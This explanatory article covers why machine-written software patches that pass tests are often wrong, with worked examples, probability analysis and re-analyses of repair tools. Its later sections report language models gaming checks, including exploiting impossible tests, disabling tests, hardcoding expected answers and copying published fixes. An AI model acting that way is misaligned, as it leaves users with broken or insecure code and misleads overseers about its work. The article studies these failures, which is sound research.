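# Patch overfitting: machine-written software fixes that pass the tests and are still wrong

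## What makes a patch correct, and why passing tests does not show it

In automated program repair, software writes patches, which are changes to a program's code meant to remove bugs. A bug, or fault, is a place where the program does something other than what its makers intended. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take over a server. Researchers have built repair tools since 2009. The early ones searched through small edits to the faulty code, while today language models write patches for whole projects. People still usually judge a patch by running the patched program on a set of tests, and they count the patch as a success if the program passes. Many patches pass and are still wrong. Researchers call this problem overfitting, a term from statistics for models that fit their data closely but fail on new data.

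### How repair tools work

A test runs a program, or part of one, on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A project's collection of tests is its test suite. Programmers rerun existing tests after each change to check whether it has broken something that used to work, and tests used this way are called regression tests. An oracle is whatever determines whether the program's behaviour is right, such as an expected value inside a test, a crash detector or a human judge.

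Security testers use a proof of concept (PoC), which is an input that triggers a vulnerability. Some authors call it a proof of vulnerability. Many PoCs come from fuzzing, which is running a program on a very large number of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Because a program can misuse its memory and keep running, testers often add a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports the error. A PoC and a sanitizer together make a precise check, but *P2Patch* (2026) points out that this check exists only for failures that a sanitizer or crash detector can observe. A flaw that lets one customer open another customer's files, for example, does not cause a crash for the check to detect.

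*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard form of repair. The tool receives the faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It finds the statements most likely to be at fault, generates candidate patches for them, runs the tests and keeps the patches that pass. Tools differ mainly in how they generate candidates. GenProg, one of the earliest, copies code from elsewhere in the same program. Nopol turns the tests into a logical constraint and uses a solver to find an expression that satisfies it.

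Language-model agents follow a looser version of the same loop. The model reads a description of the bug, explores the project, edits files and runs commands, and repeats this until it submits a patch or uses up its budget. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) contrasts this with pipelines that locate the fault, repair it and validate the patch in fixed stages. For vulnerabilities, agents typically use the same checks as the system in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), which compiles the patched code, reruns the known PoCs with sanitizers on, and runs the project's functionality tests if it has any. An agent that sees a test fail revises its patch and tries again. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, warns that such a test has helped to choose the patch and is therefore no longer independent evidence for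 it.

### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A plausible patch passes every check that the tool or its users apply. A correct patch removes the fault and leaves all other intended behaviour unchanged. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a patch that "fixes and only fixes the bug". An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct.

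Yu and colleagues define patch correctness in terms of sets of inputs. Let B be the set of inputs on which the faulty program misbehaves, and C the set on which it behaves correctly. Let R be the inputs in B that a patch repairs, and D the inputs in C that it breaks. A perfect patch has R = B and D empty. A patch can fail in either or both of two ways. It is incomplete if R is smaller than B, and it introduces a regression if D is not empty.

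Their toy example shows how easily this happens. A program takes a whole number x and should return x + 1 for every x from 1 to 7, and x − 1 otherwise. A mistake in one condition gives wrong answers for 5, 6 and 7. Suppose the tests cover the inputs 0, 1, 7 and 10. A tool can pass all four with the condition 0 < x < 10, which fixes every faulty input but breaks 8 and 9, which used to work. If the tests instead cover 0, 1, 6 and 8, the condition 0 < x < 7 passes and breaks nothing, but 7 is still wrong. The right condition, 0 < x < 8, also passes both sets of tests, so neither set can distinguish it from the wrong condition that passes the same tests.

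The same thing happens in real code. Xiong and colleagues describe a Java text-replacement method that failed when one of its lists contained an empty entry. The correct repair skips the empty entries. The repair tool Nopol produced a patch that ran the replacement loop only when an unrelated setting was on. That setting happened to be on in every test that had passed and off in every test that had failed, so all the tests then gave the expected output.

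Adding tests helps, but software can generate thousands of inputs without being able to determine the correct output for any of them. Testers call this the oracle problem. Yu and colleagues give the example of a calculator that subtracts instead of adding whenever the first number is 10. A common kind of test generator uses the program's current output as the expected output. Given the inputs 10 and 8, it writes a test that requires the answer 2, so a repair tool must keep the bug to pass the test. Crash detection avoids this problem because a crash is almost always wrong, whatever the correct output is. That makes it attractive for security repair, but a program that no longer crashes may still behave incorrectly.

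### Four ways to pass and be wrong

*SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, requires an effective security patch to fix the vulnerability, add no new bug or vulnerability, and preserve the program's function. Plausible patches fail these requirements in four ways, and each has different consequences when an attacker is involved.

The crudest patches hide the symptom. In a case from Xiong and colleagues, a charting library threw an error when drawing a chart with no data. The repair tool jKali inserted a line that made the drawing method stop immediately. The tests passed because they checked only that no error occurred, but the method no longer drew charts. The security equivalent is a check added at the line where the program crashes, when the mistake lies somewhere earlier. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) found that language-model tools tend to produce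 such patches when they receive too much unfiltered context. The mistake stays in the program, and an attacker may reach it by another route even though the PoC no longer works. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) calls a fix that stops the PoC but breaks part of the feature strictly worse than no fix, because it gives false assurance. People do stop looking at a hole they believe is closed, but the claim goes too far as a general rule, since a patch that blocks the one attack in circulation at least gives developers more time.

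An incomplete fix blocks some ways of triggering a fault and leaves others open. This is more serious for a vulnerability than for an ordinary bug, because attackers may search for inputs that users would only hit by chance, and a published patch shows them where to look. People write incomplete fixes too, and the changelog of PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers, contains a chain of them. CVE-2012-1823 (a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) let attackers inject arguments into PHP-CGI, a component that connects PHP to a web server. The changelog describes CVE-2024-4577 as a bypass of that vulnerability, and CVE-2024-8926 as a bypass of CVE-2024-4577.

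A behaviour-breaking fix removes the fault but damages something users rely on. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested repairs of applications that pass a language model's output to other code. Between 11.3% and 24.8% of the failed cases were patches that stopped the unsafe behaviour but broke normal use. Project tests do not always catch this damage. *DeepDiff* (2026) describes an incorrect patch to the smart-card software OpenSC that builds, passes the developers' tests and stops the crash on the proof-of-concept input, but changes how the program treats other inputs. Such a patch gives attackers no new way in, but it can severely harm users and operators, for example by causing an outage when a server rejects legitimate requests.

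A patch can also add a new vulnerability. The PoC cannot reveal it, because the PoC tests only for the old one, and ordinary regression tests seldom include attacks. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) warns that a patch may compile, pass a unit test and still replace one weakness with another. The survey infers this from research on the security of model-written code in general, so the warning is a reason to check patches but does not show how often this happens. An incomplete fix leaves some of the old danger in place, whereas a new vulnerability can make a system easier to attack than it was before the patch.

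### A worked example: the PHP range() crash

PHP's range() function builds a list of values between two endpoints. For example, range(1, 3) gives 1, 2 and 3, and range('A', 'E') gives the letters from A to E. A digit in quotation marks is text in PHP, but if either endpoint is such a digit, range() interprets both endpoints as numbers, according to *Define proper semantics for range() function*, the proposal behind the function's overhaul in version 8.3. The overhaul also made range() throw errors for endpoints of incompatible types.

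PHP 8.3 contained a bug, tracked as GH-13094, that made some mixed calls crash. Le and colleagues include it in a benchmark of past security bugs and explain the cause. PHP labels each value internally with a number for its type. To decide whether it was dealing with text, the code added the two endpoints' type numbers and compared the sum with twice the number for text. If the sum was smaller, the call went to the numeric branch; otherwise the code read both endpoints as text. This check can go wrong when one type number is below the number for text and the other is above it, because their sum can reach the threshold even though neither endpoint is text. Le and colleagues give range(9.9, []), with a fraction and an empty list, as their proof of concept. PHP tries to read text where there is none and crashes. The project's changelog records the bug under a different call, range(9.9, '0'),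 which mixes a fraction with a digit in text form.

PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types, so that mixed calls of the permitted kind go to the numeric branch. A more defensive patch leaves the sum alone and adds a check just before the dangerous read that throws an error if either endpoint is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the regression tests that existed before the fix. But for range(9.9, '0'), the developers' patch returns a list that counts down from 9.9 in steps of one, while the defensive patch throws an error.

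| Check | What a pass establishes | Developers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The code still compiles | Pass | Pass |
| PoC | The known crashing input no longer crashes | Pass | Pass |
| Old regression tests | Behaviour covered by those tests still works | Pass | Pass |
| Developers' new test | range(9.9, '0') returns the intended list | Pass | Fail |

The defensive patch is far from the worst outcome. It prevents the crash, and its guard affects only calls that would have crashed, so it breaks nothing that worked in that version. It is wrong because the call is supposed to succeed in PHP. No test in the old suite checked for that. The developers added one with their fix, so a repair tool run the day before would have had no test that distinguished the two patches.

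### Who decides what is correct

The PHP case is easy to judge because the developers' test and the language's rules agree. For many bugs, nobody has written down the intended behaviour, so researchers need a substitute.

The usual standard for correctness is the developer's patch. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) calls a patch plausible if it passes all tests. Two of its authors then inspected the plausible patches and counted them as correct if they were semantically equivalent to the developer's, meaning that they behaved the same way even if the code was different. Comparing the text alone would be too strict. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed in syntax from the developers' versions, some of them changing a different place in the code. Requiring equivalent behaviour can also be too strict, because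 a developer's patch includes incidental choices unrelated to the bug and may have faults of its own.

Other studies run additional tests that the repair tool did not see. If the expected results in those tests are right, the number of patches that fail is a minimum for the number that are wrong, since further tests might catch more. This condition does not always hold. Wu and colleagues describe researchers who strengthened the tests for a benchmark of 500 tasks and found that their new tests for 53 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, so a valid fix written differently could have failed them. They revised or removed those tests, but a study that skips this step may overcount wrong patches.

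People can consider things no test covers when they judge a patch, but they do not always agree. For *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), 35 professional developers judged whether machine-made patches were equivalent to the original human-written ones, with five developers to each patch. All five agreed on 118 of 189 patches, or 62%. None of the developers maintained the projects, so they too were guessing at some of the intentions. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* compared patches from its own tool, Kumushi, with those from OpenAI's Codex. Human experts preferred Kumushi's by a margin of 20%, a gap that the automated checks did not show, though a preference is weaker than a verdict of correct or incorrect.

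Whether a patch counts as correct can depend on the standard used to judge it. Both PHP patches succeed when judged by the PoC and the old tests, but one fails when the developers' test is added. An error rate for machine-written patches therefore needs to be reported with the standard used, and rates based on different standards are not directly comparable.

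## Theory: how searching for a patch that passes favours wrong patches

In the earlier x + 1 example, a wrong condition passed the same tests as the right one. Usually many wrong programs do. A condition that must be true or false on each of ten inputs can behave in 2^10, or 1,024, different ways. Four tests settle four of the ten answers, which leaves 64 behaviours that pass, and 63 of those are wrong on at least one of the other six inputs. A repair tool that stops at the first passing candidate ends up with one of these 64 behaviours, and it can't use the test results to choose among them.

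### Larger searches contain more wrong patches

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied tools that write small programs from a formal specification and a grammar, which is the set of expressions the tool may use. They prove that for any number of examples fewer than all the possible inputs, a rich enough grammar allows problems in which at least one wrong candidate fits whichever examples the tool receives. They also prove that enlarging the grammar never reduces the number of wrong candidates that fit. On one benchmark problem, their tool needed 19 rounds of guessing and correction with a simple grammar and 88 with the richest one. Wrong guesses only slowed this tool down, because a checker with the full specification rejected each one and supplied a counterexample. Patch repair usually has no such checker, so the first guess that passes the tests becomes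 the patch even if it is wrong.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the wrong candidates for 69 bugs in eight large open-source programs. They used two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, which try small edits such as tightening a condition or replacing one variable with another. For each bug they built 16 search spaces. The larger spaces allowed edits in more places and more complicated expressions. For 45 of the bugs, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. For the other 24, there was typically one correct patch, and never more than four.

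Wrong patches that passed were far more common than correct ones. For the 11 of those 24 bugs that were in programs other than PHP, Prophet's standard 12-hour search found 2,564 passing patches, of which 7 were correct. For the 13 PHP bugs it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any of the other programs has.

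Searching a larger space of patches made Prophet's results worse. The largest space contained a correct patch for all 24 bugs, up from 19 in the standard space, but the first patch to pass the tests was correct for only 6 bugs, down from 15. For 11 of the other 18 bugs, a wrong patch passed first, and for 7 the search ran out of time.

Prophet succeeds fifteen times in the standard space, even though so few passing patches are correct, because it uses a statistical model of past human fixes and first tries the candidates that most resemble them. Long and Rinard conclude that repair tools need information from outside the test suite. Their other example is ClearView, which learned from normal runs of Firefox what the browser's internal values usually look like. It removed nine of ten vulnerabilities, trying at most three patches for each, but success there meant stopping the attack and keeping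 the browser running, which is a weaker standard than correctness.

### What a pass is worth

Three quantities determine how much a pass shows. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, s the chance that a correct candidate passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. Out of N candidates, πN are correct and πsN of these pass. The other (1 − π)N are wrong, and (1 − π)fN of these pass. The share of passing candidates that are correct is therefore

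P(correct | passes) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

This is an instance of Bayes' rule. Suppose a tool gets one candidate in five right (π = 0.2), correct candidates always pass (s = 1), and the tests miss a quarter of the wrong ones (f = 0.25). Out of 100 candidates, all 20 correct ones pass and so do 20 of the 80 wrong ones, so a passing patch is correct 50% of the time. If a better tool gets half its candidates right and the tests stay the same, 50 correct and 12.5 wrong candidates pass on average, and the figure rises to 80%. The reliability of a passing patch therefore depends on the tool that wrote it as well as on the tests.

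Better tests help by lowering f. With π = 0.2, cutting f from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the share of passing patches that are correct from 50% to 83%. *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* shows this effect on small student programs, using formal specifications to judge the patches. The researchers ran Nopol on 57 faulty versions of a routine that finds the median of three numbers. With the original 13 tests, 11 patches passed and 4 were correct. With 125 more tests, only the 4 correct ones passed. But for a routine that splits a number into digits, two wrong patches still passed after the researchers added about 1,000 tests. Patch filters, which automatically classify patches as correct or wrong, are also meant to lower f.

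The value of f also depends on which model writes the code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured it for 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, using a much larger test suite to decide which programs were correct. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. An f measured for one model therefore cannot be assumed for its successor. A stronger model's passing programs can still be correct more often, because its π is also higher. If a hypothetical weak model is right 10% of the time and has f = 0.015, 88% of its passing programs are correct. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time and has f = 0.31, the figure is 97%. This is consistent with *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl,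 Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which found on the same exercises that passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong.

### Trying until something passes

Suppose a tool cannot produce a correct patch for some bug, as was the case for 45 of Long and Rinard's 69 bugs. If each wrong candidate has a probability f = 0.05 of passing the tests, the chance that the tests reject all of 50 independent candidates is 0.95^50, or about 8%. So there is about a 92% chance that at least one wrong patch passes and the tool reports success on a bug it cannot fix.

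Repeated attempts therefore lower the quality of the patches a tool delivers across many bugs. Suppose the tool fixes 50 of 100 bugs on the first try and can never fix the other 50. Correct patches always pass, f is again 0.05, and the tool stops working on a bug once a patch passes.

| Maximum tries per bug | Bugs with a correct patch | Bugs with a wrong patch that passes (average) | Share of passing patches that are correct |
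|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| 50 | 50 | 46 | 52% |

The additional tries produce no correct patches in this example. Real cases are less extreme, since some bugs are fixed on the second or tenth try, but Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern on HumanEval. The more tries they allowed, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong, because models solved the easy exercises within a few tries and the later tries all went to hard ones. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit for all four models they plotted was five tries or fewer, even if computing is free, and it drops to zero if the harm is great enough.

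Iyengar gives an exact formula for a tool that makes N independent tries at a bug and submits one of its passing candidates at random. The chance of submitting a correct patch is P(correct | passes) times the chance that at least one candidate passes. More tries raise only the second factor, so with π = 0.2, s = 1 and f = 0.25, the chance never exceeds 50%, however many tries the tool makes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of drawing thousands of answers per problem, already warned that unit tests can accept wrong code and that this matters for repeated sampling.

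The 92% figure assumes that every wrong candidate has the same 5% chance of passing the tests, regardless of whether the others passed. In practice, some bugs have much weaker tests than others, and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the tests accept every wrong candidate for one bug in twenty and none for the rest. The average f is still 5%, but 50 tries now produce a wrong passing patch for only 5% of the bugs. Iyengar measured how much such differences can affect the rate of correct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them, but the measured success rates implied only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

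If candidates do not influence one another, 50 tries with an average f of 5% give at most 92%, and variation between bugs lowers that figure. Tools that learn from their failures can exceed 92%. An agent that reads the output of a failed test does not repeat the same guess, and it may move towards a correct patch or towards one that merely passes.

### Agents that revise until the checks pass

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) tested such revision on 449 issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. For each issue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the issue's description. In 229 cases the patch passed that test straight away, but 50 of these patches (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests, which the model had not seen. For the other 220 issues, the model could revise the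 patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. After revision, 22 of these patches passed, and 14 of the 22 (64%) failed the hidden tests.

The issues that needed revision were probably harder, which explains part of this gap. But the model also fitted some of the revised code to the test. One issue concerned how Django, a web framework, displays structured data. The revised patch gave the right output for the simple value in the generated test, but for data that cannot be converted to the standard format it displayed a placeholder for an empty value. When the model could not see the test and was told only whether its patch had passed, 8 of the 14 passing patches were still wrong.

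Giving an agent more freedom may make overfitting more likely. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, with Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure. Of SWE-agent's patches, 17–26% passed the agent's own test for the bug but failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 4–5% for Agentless. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that freedom caused the gap.

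Le and colleagues ran an agent on 62 bugs in Go programs, with and without showing it the source code of the PoC used to check its patches. Seeing the code raised the number of patches that stopped the PoC from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Stopping the PoC therefore became weaker evidence that a patch was correct, since the share of these patches that also passed the developers' tests fell from about 60% to 51%. In the 25 C and C++ cases, where the PoC was an unreadable binary file, showing it to the agent changed neither count.

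*ImpossibleBench* (2025) covers the case where π is zero. Its coding tasks are impossible to complete honestly, so any pass means the model has exploited the tests. Frontier models often exploited them, and stronger models generally did so more. An honest agent would stop and report that it could not do the task, which is also the right response to a vulnerability it cannot fix.

### Training on test results

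Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning on code, a model writes several programs for each task, and training makes programs like those that passed the tests more likely. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that this error does not average out as random noise would, because the same wrong program passes weak tests every time. This training should raise π, since most of the programs it rewards may well be correct, but it could also raise f by teaching the model to write wrong programs that pass.

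There is evidence that models learn to exploit the checks. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Baker and others in which reinforcement learning led frontier models to disable tests instead of improving the code. Zhang's literature review describes 2026 experiments on models that hardcode known test cases by writing the expected answers directly into the program. In some of these experiments, researchers planted weaknesses for the model to find, so those results show that exploitation can arise but not how common it is in ordinary training.

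*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an account by the model's own developers, reports an early tendency towards reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In repository repair, the model often searched for the project's published fix and copied it. The developers then prepared the training environments to counter such leaks and added examples in which the model recognises and corrects its faulty reasoning. A copied fix may well be correct, but copying doesn't help with a new vulnerability, which has no published fix.

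*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined realistic mistakes in the software that assigns rewards, such as treating printed text as proof that a program works. Simple search methods reliably found wrong answers that earned high rewards, though mostly in a synthetic test setting. Le and colleagues warn that if developers train models on patches that merely pass a benchmark, the models will learn to write more surface-level fixes. They argue this from how training works and did not measure it.

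Zhang's own experiment is the best counterevidence. In each of five runs, Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 short tasks for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 additional tests per task. On new tasks, the copy trained on the stronger tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. The weak tests had rewarded many wrong programs. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests found that about 48% were wrong, while the rest failed because of problems with the stronger tests or similar artefacts. But such passes did not become more frequent during training, and the model had made the same mistakes before training. Two other model families gave similar results.

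These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and the tasks were a few lines long. A model of that size may miss exploits that a stronger one would find, and Zhang makes no claim beyond this scale. The experiment shows that rewarding wrong programs need not make a model worse. It does not show whether the same holds for the large models that now write security patches, for which the reports of disabled tests and copied fixes are more relevant.

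## Re-examining the patches of early repair tools

GenProg, the best known of the early repair tools, improves patches by a process modelled on evolution. It first uses the tests to identify statements that are probably at fault. It makes a population of random variants of the program by deleting statements there or copying in statements from elsewhere in the program, on the theory that a program with a mistake in one place often has the correct code in another. Each variant gets a score based on how many tests it passes, and high-scoring variants are more likely to be combined and mutated in the next round. GenProg stops when a variant passes every test or time runs out.

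In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, for about $8 each. They counted a bug as fixed if a patch passed the tests, as did the developers of two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair, which tries random single edits, was run on 24 of GenProg's 55 bugs and fixed them all. AE, which searches in a fixed order and skips edits it recognises as equivalent, fixed 54 of the 105.

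### The 2015 re-analysis

GenProg's developers had published their patches and test scripts, so others could check them. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, rebuilt the patched programs, ran them on the test inputs and checked whether the output was correct. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong result on at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed.

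The scripts that ran the tests were at fault. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally means it finished without an error. A patched program could produce a wrong image and still pass. For PHP, the test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the newly patched copy of PHP. If a patch damaged PHP so badly that the test script crashed, GenProg could still accept the patch, because it read only a part of the exit status that stays at zero after a crash. Of the 196 PHP patches reported as successes, 29 actually passed the tests.

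Qi and colleagues then examined the patches that did pass and found that few were correct. The table counts bugs rather than patches because a tool may produce several patches for one bug. It includes Kali, a tool they built for comparison.

| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passes | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
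| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of the paper's authors, had built competing repair tools, so they had an interest in the result. But the paper includes a failing test for each patch judged wrong, so readers don't have to rely on the authors' judgement. A fairer objection is that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program does, which no tool could have inferred from a fault. Even with those 36 excluded, GenProg correctly fixed at most 2 of the remaining 69.

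### Patches that delete the feature

Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting code or making the program leave a function early. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Qi and colleagues explain that often a single test triggered the bug and no other test used the feature that contained it. Removing the feature made the failing test pass and broke nothing that the tests covered. Some of these patches left programs unable to do ordinary work, such as decompressing non-empty files.

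Some of the deletions opened security holes, leaving the programs less safe than they were with the original bug. One version of libtiff had a faulty check against integer overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The check sometimes rejected valid input, which made a test fail. No test contained input that the check should reject, so the tools could pass all the tests by removing it. This brought back CVE-2006-2025, an old vulnerability that lets a remote attacker run code on the victim's machine. In another program, the tools removed an overcautious check that had been preventing a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

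Kali shows how little the other tools' more elaborate search had added. It can only force an if-condition to be always true or always false, make a function return early, or delete code, and it had at most 1,700 candidate patches to try for any bug. It still produced correct patches for at least as many bugs as the other tools. For two of its three correct patches, the developers' fix also just deleted an if-statement. Qi and colleagues do not recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they found its patches useful for locating them, since many changed the same line or function as the developers' fix.

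They also tested whether better tests would lead GenProg to correct patches. They repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those, GenProg produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely build a correct patch, as discussed in the previous section. Another is that most of the bugs had only one failing test. The original program then scores just one test below a full pass, so the score gives the search almost no guidance.

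In an earlier study of how easily developers could maintain GenProg's patches, participants did as well with them as with human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising if most of the patches only delete code, and that nothing in the study indicates whether any participant noticed that the patches were wrong. The participants were asked about maintenance, so the study does not measure how well reviewers catch errors when looking for them.

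### Held-out tests on student programs

Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting with a second set of tests instead of by reading the code. One of them, Claire Le Goues, had helped create GenProg. They collected 998 faulty versions of six homework programs from an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests: one that the instructor wrote from the requirements, and one that the tool KLEE mostly generated to exercise every branch of a model solution. The researchers gave one set to the repair tool and held the other back to judge the patch.

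GenProg and RSRepair each found a passing patch for nearly 60% of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, while AE's median patch passed 50%. Each program had only six to ten held-out tests, so a typical GenProg or RSRepair patch failed about two.

Smith and colleagues also gave the tools random portions of the instructor's tests, from a quarter to all of them. Patches tended to do better on the held-out tests when the tool had more tests to work with, but the relationship was loose. The more tests a program already passed, the more likely RSRepair's patch was to break other behaviour, and the patched program was often worse than the original. This matters in practice because software in use usually passes almost all its tests.

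The choice of tests mattered as much as their number. Patches built with KLEE's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on KLEE's. One assignment was to return the median of three numbers, and one student's program failed when the first number was the largest and the third was the median. GenProg's patch returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The patch passed because only one of KLEE's six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and its input was 2, 0, 1, where the third number is the median. For 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the original program had failed one.

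The students overfitted too. During the course they could submit a program as often as they liked and see how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but they could not see the tests. Many of their final programs passed those tests but failed some of KLEE's. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools', though the quality of the students' fixes varied more. The students were beginners in a first programming course, so the comparison is weak evidence about experienced maintainers, whose error rates a later section covers.

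Two proposed remedies did little. Trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest change that still passed the tests made no measurable difference. Running several patched versions of a program side by side and taking the most common answer generally did not help either. When the tests were good enough to produce decent patches, the patches tended to make the same mistakes.

### Repair by solving constraints

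GenProg, RSRepair and AE guess an edit and then test it. Other tools, including Nopol, work out what values the faulty expression must produce for each test to pass, and then build an expression that produces them. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the second step with a function of x and y that must return 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both y − x and x satisfy this. Angelix, the main tool in the study, prefers the expression closest to the original code, so if the original was x − y, it chooses y − x. This is a sensible tie-break, but the test provides no evidence for either expression over the other.

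Solving the constraints exactly does not prevent overfitting, because the constraints come from the same incomplete tests. Le and colleagues tried Angelix, two variants of it with different solvers, and an older tool called SemFix. They used student programs from Smith and colleagues' collection and about 650 bugs from programming contests, where contestants see a few tests and the organisers keep many more. On the student programs, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches (75%) failed at least one held-out test, as did 44 of 81 (54%) on the contest programs. The other tools did worse, with failure rates of up to about 90%. These rates are not directly comparable with Smith and colleagues' median of 75% of tests passed, because here a patch that fails even one held-out test counts as a failure.

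Le and colleagues conclude that the number of tests mattered less for these tools than it had for GenProg. On the student programs, Angelix's failure rate fell only from 84% with a quarter of the tests to 75% with all of them. The contest programs fit this conclusion less well, since Angelix's failure rate there fell from 79% with three-quarters of the visible tests to 54% with all of them. These programs had only about three visible tests each, so losing one may remove the only visible test of some part of the program's behaviour.

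They also tried nine bugs from large Java projects, chosen because the developers' fixes were short enough to compare by hand. For every bug, at least one of three solvers produced a patch equivalent to the developers'. This shows that such tools can repair real software, but nine bugs selected for simple fixes can't be used to estimate a success rate. Agreement between solvers also didn't guarantee a correct patch. For one bug, two solvers produced the same wrong patch and the third produced a correct one.

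### Java bugs and generated tests

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (Martinez, Xuan and colleagues, 2018) covers a broader sample of real software: 224 bugs from four open-source projects in Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. The researchers ran Nopol, jGenProg and jKali, the last two being Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The tools produced 84 patches that passed the tests, for 47 of the bugs. After more than ten days of reading, the researchers judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide on the other 12 because they lacked specialist knowledge. The correct patches fixed nine bugs. The projects had about 12,000 tests in total, so overfitting was not just a result of the poor test scripts used with GenProg. Even with that many tests, jKali produced passing patches for 22 bugs by removing or skipping code, and only one of those patches was correct.

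An obvious response is to generate more tests automatically. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017) tried this on the same 224 bugs in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*. Their test generator, EvoSuite, takes the faulty program's current output as correct, so some of its tests require the bug to stay, as in the earlier calculator example. They therefore could not reject every patch that failed a generated test. For jGenProg, they collected all passing patches found in two hours and chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. For Nopol, they added the generated tests one at a time and dropped any test that left Nopol unable to find a patch.

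The extra tests often changed the patch but rarely made it correct. With jGenProg, they changed the patch in 615 of 810 runs but fixed no additional bugs. jGenProg had correctly repaired five bugs without the extra tests, but for four of these the new method chose a wrong patch in some runs. Choosing the patch that changes the least behaviour helps to avoid damage elsewhere, but can also favour a patch that fixes only a small part of the bug.

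With Nopol, the new method kept all three correct patches and produced one more. The additional patch fixed a block of code that was supposed to run only when a certain product was greater than zero but also ran when it was zero. Nopol's original patch added a condition that the product be less than zero. No number could meet both the existing condition and the new one, so the block never ran. With the generated tests, Nopol instead correctly added the condition that the product not be zero.

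The 2018 revision of the study, which covers only Nopol, explains the mixed result. Yu and colleagues found that generated tests reduced the damage for 16 of the 19 bugs where patches had broken working behaviour, but did little for incomplete fixes. This is because the old program's output is a good standard only where the old program was right. The limit is serious for security patches, where incomplete fixes are especially dangerous.

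### What each method can miss

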